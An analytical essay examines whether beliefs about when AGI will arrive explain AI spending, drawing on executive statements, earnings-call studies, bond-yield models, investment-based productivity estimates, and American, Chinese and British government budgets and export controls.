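In 2025 companies announced ever larger data centres while some well-known figures in AI seemed to become less confident that AGI was near. In an essay that year, *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, dcahn called this surprising. Companies were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of new capacity, which dcahn thought "nothing short of AGI" could justify. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was dead. Altman had written of a "gentle singularity", and the researcher Andrej Karpathy had forecast "a decade of agents" rather than AGI in 2027.

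Of the three, only Karpathy was clearly talking about a date. Sutskever was talking about the limits of one method, and Altman's essay argued that the takeoff towards superintelligence had already begun. Their statements are therefore not good evidence against the claim that near dates drive spending. Sutskever and Karpathy had also left OpenAI by then, and neither controlled the budget of any company building on this scale. The people who controlled such budgets, such as Zuckerberg, were talking about superintelligence with growing confidence.

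Anyone who argues that only AGI could justify the spending is inferring a belief in AGI from the size of the data centres, so they can't also use the data centres to test whether that belief caused the spending. The argument has also become less convincing as revenue has grown. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $5 billion a year when dcahn was writing, and by October 2026 that rate had risen about sixteenfold.

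Amodei's own forecasts are a better example. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that powerful AI would come in 2026 or perhaps 2027. In February 2026, he put it one to two years away, perhaps three, which means between early 2027 and early 2029. Anthropic's commitments still rose, even though his date had slipped by about a year. This counts only slightly against the claim, because the slip was small and he had always allowed for an error of a year or two.

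OpenAI changed its spending plans without announcing a later goal than March 2028 for its automated researcher. In November 2025, Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years, or $175 billion a year. Three months later, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, or about $120 billion a year. The two figures may not cover the same spending.

### Optimism in earnings calls

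A much larger sample comes from quarterly earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of sentences about AI in these calls rose more than fivefold. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed asked whether the increase was "cheap talk".

The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) compares what American public companies said about AI on earnings calls with what they invested. For each call, Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li found the sentences that contained a term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", counted the positive words in them and subtracted the negative ones. They divided the result by the number of sentences in the whole call. A call of 400 sentences with twelve positive and four negative words in its AI sentences would score 0.02.

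A company counted as "AI-positive" in any quarter when its score was at least one standard deviation above the average for 2012 to 2025. Almost no companies qualified in 2016, but nearly 25% did by the third quarter of 2025. In the first three quarters of that year, investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by the others. From early 2024 on, AI-positive companies accounted for all the growth in capital investment, while the others' combined investment fell slightly. Research and development spending followed a similar pattern.

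Most of this growth came from a few companies. AI-positive companies increased their capital investment by 11 percent in 2025, and those in the top 1 percent of all companies by assets contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta accounted for most of those 10 points. Many other companies were equally optimistic about AI but did not invest significantly more.

Kalyani and Li show that investment by the biggest companies was correlated with how positively they talked about AI, but they did not measure anyone's timeline. An executive who tells investors that AI sales are strong gets a good score whether they expect AGI next year or never. The spending may also cause the talk. Alphabet spent $24 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2025, and its executives almost certainly had to justify that to shareholders. In 2023, when talk of AI was already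 increasing rapidly, investment grew more slowly at companies that spoke positively about AI than at the others.

### Demand, rivals, money and chips

Those executives said they were spending to meet customer demand. Alphabet said it was investing "due to the demand we’re experiencing from cloud customers", and Amazon said much the same about its own cloud business. On this account, the cloud companies would spend heavily even if their leaders thought AGI was decades away.

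But some of the largest cloud customers are AI companies that expect AGI soon. Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft. So even if Nadella is sceptical about AGI, Microsoft is building data centres for people who expect it. Part of what Microsoft and Google call present demand depends on Altman's and Amodei's beliefs about the future, and it could shrink quickly if they or their investors changed their minds.

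Fear of being left behind can also keep a company's spending high even if it doesn't expect AGI soon. Amodei pointed out that a company that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers to competitors with better ones. Each company therefore has to keep up for as long as the others continue, whether AGI is two years away or twenty. The companies are still racing, but more because of their rivals' next products than because of when AGI might arrive.

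Easily available money has a similar effect. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, and Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. According to dcahn, debt funded much of the 2025 building boom. Companies in this position might cut back if lenders became nervous, even if their own expectations had not changed. Lenders may also be generous because they believe in a near date themselves. Economists have tried to infer investors' expectations from bond yields and total investment.

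Limited chip supply also weakens the connection between beliefs and spending. The first reason Amodei gave for not ordering $10 trillion of computing to start in mid-2027 was that nobody could produce that much. Two companies with very different timelines might therefore both buy everything they can get. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers also compete with it and might keep scarce capacity for themselves. A long contract protects against that, so signing one may reflect fear of a shortage as much as confidence in a timeline.

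### Can anyone believe what executives say?

Companies that need investors' money have a reason to state short timelines, and even warnings can serve as advertising. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, repeated the call to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, while the company was signing some of its largest contracts.

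Incentives can also favour scepticism. When Nadella mocked companies that declare they have reached AGI, Microsoft had a contract that would have limited its own access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI made such a declaration. He may well have been sincere, but he also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on these claims.

A prospectus is a little more reliable than an interview, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But they can also sue over a risk that the company failed to mention, so lawyers tend to include remote possibilities. Anthropic's warning that AI might "imminently" accelerate its research is good evidence that its staff took the possibility seriously, but weaker evidence that they thought it likely.

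Companies' private documents would provide a better test. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had worked out its computing purchases carefully and that some of its competitors had apparently "not written down the spreadsheet". If such a spreadsheet gives probabilities for when powerful AI and its revenue will arrive, comparing successive versions would show whether the company bought more computing power, or gave more of it to research, after its forecasts changed.

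## What do financial markets imply about arrival dates?

Economists have tried to infer bond buyers' expectations about AI from government bond yields, and technology companies' expectations from the amounts they invest. The interest rate bond buyers accept depends partly on how rich they expect to become, and therefore on what they expect from AI. Unlike executives, who often benefit from announcing that AGI is near, bond buyers usually have nothing to gain from saying so. Bond yields suggest that explosive growth is distant or unlikely, while company investment suggests that a large change has already begun.

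### Why expecting to be rich raises interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that short timelines would raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices reflect what is known.) The standard formula for the real rate on a safe loan, with the risk of extinction added, is

r = ρ + γg + x

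Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's discount rate, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. The parameter γ measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes 1 percent richer values an additional dollar 1 percent less.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and many would like to borrow. They can't all borrow at once, so the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend. People who expect to die before then have little reason to save either. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because growth may raise them while a risk of extinction lowers them.

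Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and nobody fears extinction. The real interest rate is then 3 percent if people expect growth of 2 percent a year, and 11 percent if they expect growth of 10 percent. With γ at 2, the rates are 5 and 21 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds one percentage point to each rate.

Investors are probably uncertain about all of this, so the table averages the value of a thirty-year bond over the possible futures, with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1.

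| What investors expect | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2 percent throughout | 3.0% |
| A 10 percent chance that growth jumps to 10 percent after ten years | 3.3% |
| No jump, but a 10 percent chance of extinction within thirty years | 3.4% |
| A 50 percent chance that growth jumps after ten years | 4.7% |
| A certain jump after twenty years | 5.7% |
| A certain jump after ten years | 8.3% |

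A small chance of fast growth barely changes interest rates, because bonds keep their value if that growth doesn't happen. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident transformative AI will arrive soon, but weak evidence that they put the chance below one in ten. A one-in-ten chance might be enough to make a company or government race.

Interest rates also affect racing directly. In the earlier patent-race example, a firm's expected prize was 0.286V at a 5 percent discount rate. If everyone came to expect fast growth and the rate rose by eight percentage points, the expected prize would fall to 0.233V, with the dates and V unchanged. A company that expects AGI soon is better off if its lenders do not, because it can borrow at a lower rate.

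### What long-term rates show

Real rates were low when Chow and colleagues made their argument. The American ten-year rate was 1.6 percent and had recently been below −1 percent. In autumn 2021 Britain had sold a fifty-year bond at −2.4 percent, which would reduce the purchasing power of £100 to about £30 over its term. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

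Rates are much higher now. The American ten-year real yield, the yearly return after inflation for someone who holds the bond to maturity, was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In August the Treasury sold thirty-year inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) shows that the thirty-year real yield averaged only 0.56 percent in 2012.

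Halperin does not take the higher rates as a sign that investors expect transformative AI soon. In an interview recorded in March, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), he put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75 percent and called it within historical norms. He was looking for signs that the economy would grow roughly 30 percent a year. He said a rise to 5 percent growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. The thirty-year real rate had reached only about 2.95 percent by 24 September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026), so the later rise gives Halperin little reason to change his mind.

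A less extreme belief would fit recent yields more easily. According to St. Louis Fed data, the thirty-year real yield averaged 2.58 percent in December 2025 and rose by nearly 0.4 percentage points by late September. In the simple model behind the table, yields could rise that much if investors raised their estimate of the chance of a growth jump after ten years from zero to about 13 percent.

That calculation attributes the whole increase to AI growth, but there are several other explanations. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the increase to the American budget deficit, while Tipswatch points mostly to an inflation shock. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that a JPMorgan Private Bank strategist does see a possible AI productivity boom in the figures.

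AI companies can also push up interest rates by borrowing, even if none of their lenders expects AGI. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise in real rates to bond sales by AI companies and governments. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also reports that investment in data centres pushes rates up, but that weaker housing investment is offsetting this effect for now.

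Some bondholders may not respond to news about growth. Kotok speculates that the Treasury struggled to buy back long bonds in September because their owners had matched them to payments due far in the future. A pension fund in that position might keep its bonds even if its managers became convinced that AGI was near.

### Yields fall when new models come out

Measuring investors' reactions to AI news avoids some of these problems, because deficits and inflation shocks don't usually arrive on the day of a model release. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies these reactions. An extended version from July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the GPT-3.5 model behind the first ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

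The study tracked ordinary Treasury bonds with one to thirty years left to run, and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) with two to twenty, from 30 trading days before each AI model release to 30 days after. Average Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline typically began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

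Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to split the releases into two groups. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group. They changed less around the second, and those changes were not statistically significant.

The evidence that yields fall is good but not overwhelming. A comparison with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years tested whether chance could explain the pattern. After correction for the number of bonds examined, the result for the 17 "faster" releases was statistically significant over both 15 days (p = 0.007) and 30 days (p = 0.040) on each side of the release. For all 30 releases together, it was significant only over the shorter period (p = 0.039, against 0.132 for the longer one). A second test, which shifted the bond data in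 time, gave weaker results. More than half of the releases were in 2025, often only weeks apart, and leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates makes the result insignificant.

The direction of the change is harder to explain than its size. By the formula, if γ is 2, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in yields means that expected consumption growth fell by about 0.05 points a year. Thirty such releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points. In the simplest model, the fall in yields could instead mean that each release took about 0.1 points off the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or a world so rich that money stops mattering. It would be strange for news of faster AI progress to have either effect.

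One alternative is that AI raises the demand for safe assets. If most of the gains go to wealthy people, who save a larger share of their income, they will buy more bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that AI could lower real rates in this way for some years even if it eventually speeds up growth. In a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which Andrews and Farboodi discuss, AI speeds up growth and makes owners of risky assets richer, but the people whose saving sets bond yields rely on safe bonds and expect to consume less.

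Andrews and Farboodi also cite Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Closed models may keep more of the profit in a few hands, which would fit these explanations, although the two kinds of release differ in other ways. Another theory is that faster growth makes American government debt safer, but the price of insurance against an American default did not move as it would if that were the cause.

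Growth may also come as new products rather than more of the old ones. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 2040 has a strong reason to save for it, even if they expect to be richer by then.

These alternatives weaken the argument from low rates, since investors might come to expect an earlier arrival even as yields fell. But their effect would have to be very large to offset a firm expectation of 10 percent growth, which adds about five percentage points to the thirty-year rate in the example above. The yield changes around model releases are about a fiftieth of that.

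### Working backwards from investment

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers expected productivity from spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It assumes that the last dollar these companies invest breaks even. Under that assumption, the companies must expect enough additional output to justify their data centres.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, output depends on capital and productivity, and a profit-maximising company keeps its capital in proportion to its productivity. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that this spending only replaced the quarter of AI capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, which implies that the companies had about $620 billion of capital.

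They then treat the investment of 2024 to 2027, which they put at $2,452 billion, as a response to a single jump in productivity by a factor F. In the first year, the companies replace worn-out capital and expand to the new level. For the next three years, they only replace what wears out. The total is

620 × (0.25 + (F − 1) + 0.75F) = 2,452

which gives F ≈ 2.7. Productivity in the AI sector would therefore be 2.7 times as high as before.

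The estimate is fairly sensitive to the inputs. The first row of the table is Wachter and Wachter's result, and the other rows are calculated from their formula under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7 |
| Spending in 2027 only matches 2026 | 2.4 |
| Equipment lasts six years instead of four | 2.3 |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and continues unchanged | 4.4 |

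The 2027 figure matters because it makes up 44 percent of the total, and no company had issued formal guidance for that year. The factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle when calculated separately for each company.

A jump by a factor of 2.7 would add only about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, because the AI sector produced about 3 percent of output before the boom. Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size, with even odds of one in 2029 and another in 2030. One more jump would raise the gain in GDP to 20 percent, and two would raise it to 58 percent.

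The even odds were chosen to represent maximum uncertainty, and the dates cover a period for which industry forecasts exist. Neither was derived from the investment data. The spending may therefore show how large a change companies think has already happened, but it doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive.

### Why the two methods disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when both methods are applied to the same amount of growth. Wachter and Wachter calculate that, with risk aversion of 3, the safe real rate would be 3.63 percent without AI, 3.81 percent after the first jump, and only 4.18 percent after two more. The calculation assumes a 4 percent yearly chance of further jumps after 2030, but holds the AI sector's share of the economy fixed. The increases are small because AI is still only part of the economy and uncertainty makes people save as a precaution. Wachter and Wachter also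 estimate that faster growth could make American debt safer and lower its yield by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Bond buyers could therefore share the technology companies' more moderate expectations without demanding much higher rates.

Managers and savers may also hold different beliefs about AI. Managers can be too optimistic, as telecom managers were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Savers may know less about AI than the people building it.

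Racing creates another problem for the investment method, because a company may spend to protect what it already has. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that will bring in new income worth $70 billion today. If it doesn't build them, a rival will take $40 billion of its existing advertising business. Building therefore leaves the company $10 billion better off than not building. An economist who assumed that the new income covered the cost would estimate that income at $100 billion or more, at least 43 percent too high. If the rival reasons the same way, neither takes business from the other, and together they spend $200 billion to create $140 billion of new income, which they could do without believing that AGI is near.

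The model can show how large the error might be. The estimate of 2.7 holds for any required rate of return, as long as that rate stays the same throughout the boom. Wachter and Wachter set it at 15 percent. If fear of rivals led companies to accept 5 percent during the boom instead, the same spending would imply a productivity factor of 1.7, and at a return of zero the factor would be 1.3. If companies were prepared to lose about 4 percent a year, the spending would imply no productivity gain.

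Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that companies competing for a winner-take-all prize can invest too much as a group, but say the implied jump is still large if each company is treated as the only one that will survive. This assumption produces the range from 2.0 to 6.1. It accounts for companies that each expect to win the whole market, but not for companies that knowingly accept a poor return to keep a rival from winning.

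Spending can also understate what a company expects. A company may hold back because it fears bankruptcy, as Anthropic did, or because it has a near-monopoly and wants to protect its profits. We can't tell from total spending which of these errors is larger.

Savers might also race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that each receive a share of AI labour according to their wealth when the technology is invented. They compete to be richer than one another by that date, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. If real savers behaved like this, high rates would still suggest that they expected transformative AI, but the simple formula would overstate how much growth they expected from it.

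## Do governments fund AI according to their beliefs about timing?

Governments publish budgets, so their spending is easier to trace than bondholders' expectations. If expecting AGI sooner makes states race harder, a government that expects it within a few years should fund its development now, or use other powers to speed up its own developers and slow a rival's. Public and private money have to be counted separately, because a government may not add to its own budget when companies are already spending heavily.

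### What American officials expect

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, said that systems fitting the term AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. Trump's own advisers were less convinced. David Sacks, then his most senior adviser on AI, wrote that August that the predicted rapid take-off to AGI had not happened and that the leading models were converging in performance. That view implies that anyone is unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage soon.

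The White House later adopted grander language. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The website menu on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the order still listed "Lead the World in AI" first among the president's top priorities. By 19 November, the menu on *ICYMI* (2026), a White House notice about a television interview, listed "Lead the World in SI" first instead.

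The order mostly renames AI rather than setting a new goal. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever American law already calls AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which would include an email spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

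Trump gave the interview to Fox News in Shenzhen, where he was attending a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders (transcript in Roll Call, *Jacqui Heinrich and Laura Ingraham of Fox News Interview Donald Trump*, 2026). *Trump's China trip* (Phillips, 2026) reports that at the summit he declared the United States the world leader in "superintelligence". Under the order's definition, that is a claim about the AI America has today, and it doesn't indicate when he expects anything more powerful.

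The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race that the country intends to win. But it says the rewards will go to whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem", which is more like competing for market share than a race to a fixed endpoint. Two of the programmes it promotes are for schools. A ten-year-old who enters its national SI competition in 2026 will start work in the mid-2030s at the earliest, so the competition suits a long economic contest far better than a race that ends in 2028.

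### What Washington pays for

President Biden requested about $3 billion for civilian AI research for fiscal 2025. A national commission on AI and security had recommended in 2021 that this spending reach $32 billion a year by 2026. For fiscal 2026, Trump's White House proposed to keep AI research funding at the National Science Foundation roughly flat while cutting the agency's total budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut. The proposal shows that the White House valued AI above other sciences, but a government expecting AGI within its own term might have asked for an increase.

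Federal spending on computing for researchers has been modest too. In January 2023, a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on computers and data that academics could share. The pilot opened a year later and relied largely on equipment agencies already had and on donations from companies.

The flagship programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025. He called for an effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project in the order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. The mission connects the Energy Department's laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on problems such as fusion and new materials. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Giella mentions twelve projects in a recent round of awards, including one on separating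 chemicals and one on reasoning about what lies underground. These projects are meant to use AI for science, not to build AGI.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million for the Genesis Mission. The Manhattan Project's $2 billion was just under 1 percent of American economic output in 1944. The same share today would be more than $250 billion, or about 800 times the December announcement. The Genesis Mission will cost more than this first announcement, and it also uses laboratories that the government would have paid for anyway, but it would still have to grow enormously to justify the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

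Spending on that scale in the United States is private. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The 2024 commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI was asking Congress to add to an effort companies had already begun.

Low public spending is weak evidence of what American officials believe about AI timing. An official who expected AGI in 2028 might reasonably conclude that another $10 billion of public money would make no difference. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order from June 2026, Trump credits America's lead to the talent of its industry and to his refusal to burden it with regulation, which implies that the government helps most by not interfering.

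But companies will not buy everything such an official would want. If AI were about to give its owner power over every rival, the government should care a great deal about who controls it and whether spies can steal it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, mainly to find uses for their products. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. According to The Next Web's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the force had no budget and no legal authority.

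### Racing by permit and export ban

Federal budgets are also slow to change. Agencies begin preparing a request more than a year before the money becomes available, and Congress often passes appropriations months late. An official who expects AGI in two years may find that new funding arrives when the race is nearly over, whereas an order on permits or exports can take effect within weeks.

In January 2025, a few days before leaving office, Biden issued an order offering federal land for very large AI data centres. Developers would pay the full cost, and the target for running the centres was the end of 2027, which fits the dates that Buchanan gave two months later. Trump revoked the order that July but issued his own, which speeds up federal permits for big data centres. It is hard to infer beliefs about timing from faster permits, though, because an official who never thinks about AGI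 could sign the same order to help companies like Microsoft sell ordinary cloud services sooner.

Export controls reveal more about governments' beliefs, because they are costly and their value depends on timing. The controls on chip sales to China cost the Treasury almost nothing, but they cost American companies a lot. When the Trump administration began requiring licences for one Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, more than the government was spending on civilian AI research in a year.

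Banning chip exports to China does little if AGI arrives next year, since China would build it with chips it already has. If AGI takes twenty years, China will have time to make its own chips. The ban matters most if AGI arrives between those dates, when China's old chips have fallen behind and its factories have not caught up. The officials who tightened the controls had several motives, including concern about Chinese weapons programmes, but their policy was consistent with a belief that the important years for AI would come fairly soon.

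In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, a benefit that builds up over a long contest. Trump may also have wanted a concession for a trade deal. Even for these reasons, an official who expected a decisive advantage within two or three years would be unlikely to allow the sales.

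So the American government races mainly through permits and export rules, and the two have moved in different directions. The administration has continued to help American companies go faster. In September Trump said he was reluctant to check them because he didn't want to lose the edge over China, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But he has been less willing than Biden to slow China down.

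### Two readings of China

Much of the argument about China depends on how one term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is translated. It can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI", software that handles many different tasks without being as capable as a person. The same documents can therefore be read as evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI or that it is interested in flexible software.

On the first reading, Beijing wants AI for its factories, hospitals and public services and does not expect AGI soon. Brookings describes Chinese companies as competing over efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots and driverless taxis, though a few leaders, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba, talk about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the race a dangerous fiction, also sees little sign that the Chinese state is racing. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general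 intelligence — but U.S. companies are* similarly argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first.

In 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer notes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* in spring 2023. The sceptic answers that a couple of months later the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and said it was at an early stage. The industry ministry then made the technology a funding priority, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, and asked for data centres with 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

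The two sides also disagree about larger sums. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The sceptic compares this $28 billion a year with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, a private American data-centre project. The Chinese money also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. It includes loans and insurance, which a bank expects to profit from, so only part of it resembles public spending. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case to be stronger, especially on government policy, but warned that this could change.

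On the second reading, AGI is already a goal of the Chinese state. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces this goal from a line in the 2017 national AI plan through a series of local policies. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore "new paths" to AGI, including systems modelled on the brain. Anhui province drew up a three-year plan and gave some winners of an innovation competition subsidies worth millions. In April 2025 Shanghai followed with its own programme, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI.

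Jamestown Foundation gives most weight to the AI+ plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Jamestown argues that wide use of AI and research on AGI support each other, so evidence of the first does not count against the second. That is a fair point, but the plan's milestones concern use, and China could meet all of them without anyone building AGI. The plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for an "intelligent society" by 2035.

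The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026 and which guides policy until 2030, has similar language. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The passage closest to AGI encourages the "exploration of development pathways" toward *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI). Johanna Costigan, another contributor, notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, does not mention general AI. She infers that Beijing regards it as worth pursuing over several years but not as urgent.

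The readings disagree less about timing than their titles suggest. The local policies are good evidence that some officials want AGI, but a city that funds an institute or a competition is spending little to join a race that may be long. Neither the policies nor the plans give a date by which anyone expects AGI. On the available evidence, Beijing wants AGI but is not planning around its arrival before 2030.

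### What an essay in *Qiushi* can show

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance that described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet (cited in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

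An essay in *Qiushi* shows what the Party allows its members to read and repeat. After this one, an official can raise the danger of runaway AI without seeming eccentric. That is a real change, but most of the journal's articles are neither instructions to ministries nor statements of what Xi thinks. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. The essay also does not call for slower development.

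It also appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The editors may have had diplomacy in mind, since a warning about a shared danger suits a government that is about to discuss shared rules. Someone can also think an intelligence explosion is possible without expecting one soon.

Chinese officials often clarify a new phrase within months, and ministries then turn it into funding rules. The 2023 *People's Daily* article will have been an early sign of policy if ministries begin to cite an intelligence explosion when they allocate computing power or license new models, but mainly diplomacy if the phrase appears only in speeches to foreigners.

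China's companies may be more inclined than its government to expect AGI. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies are starting to expect AGI but not something far beyond it, even though one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". People with those expectations could invest heavily in AGI without thinking it would let anyone dominate the world.

### Money that cannot buy chips

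In mid-2025, Bank of America analysts forecast that the Chinese government's capital spending on AI would reach about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) that year, more than half the national total. That figure includes infrastructure, so it is hard to compare with the roughly $3 billion that Washington spends on civilian AI research. Even so, the Chinese government almost certainly puts more public money into AI than the US government does, although it talks less about AGI.

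Much of this pays for independence from foreign suppliers. In 2024, the state-backed chip fund known as the Big Fund raised $47 billion in its third round. A country would want its own chips for cars, phones and missiles even if nobody had thought of AGI. The DigiChina contributors describe other help, such as a proposed 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and electricity subsidies that reportedly halve the power costs of some data centres using Chinese processors. All this support makes Chinese AI cheaper to build, but it doesn't depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

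As with the AI companies, a shortage of advanced chips makes China's spending a poor guide to its beliefs about timing. Beijing's use of the chips it has, or could have, is better evidence. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several of the largest clusters, but spread them over many small and often half-idle data centres. A government in a hurry would have concentrated them. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, explains that local officials had built data centres to meet targets regardless of demand, and that the new plan is meant to restrain them and distribute existing capacity better. But the plan also proposes exploring the construction of "ultra-large" computing clusters, the sort of project that would matter for AGI.

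Brookings reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on the H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect China's own chip industry. Whether that is wise depends on how long the contest will last. Suppose China would get 10 units of computing a year with imports. Without them, it would get 4 units a year for three years and then 15 a year, because its own factories would have grown faster. After three years, China would have received a total of 30 units with imports and 12 without. The totals would be equal after about six and a half years, and after ten years China would have received 117 units without imports, compared with 100 with them.

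A government that expected a decisive advantage by 2029 should therefore have taken the chips. Beijing had other reasons to be wary, including fear of hidden access and the risk that Washington would change its mind again. But the risk of being cut off is a reason to stockpile, so it can't fully explain the limits. The import rules are better evidence of long Chinese timelines than any budget figure, because the government turned down some computing power it could have had.

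### Britain

Spending more may not give a middle power a realistic chance of winning. In its 2025 spending review, the British government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan over about four years, or about £500 million a year. The four American companies in Brookings's count plan to spend roughly a thousand times that yearly amount in 2026.

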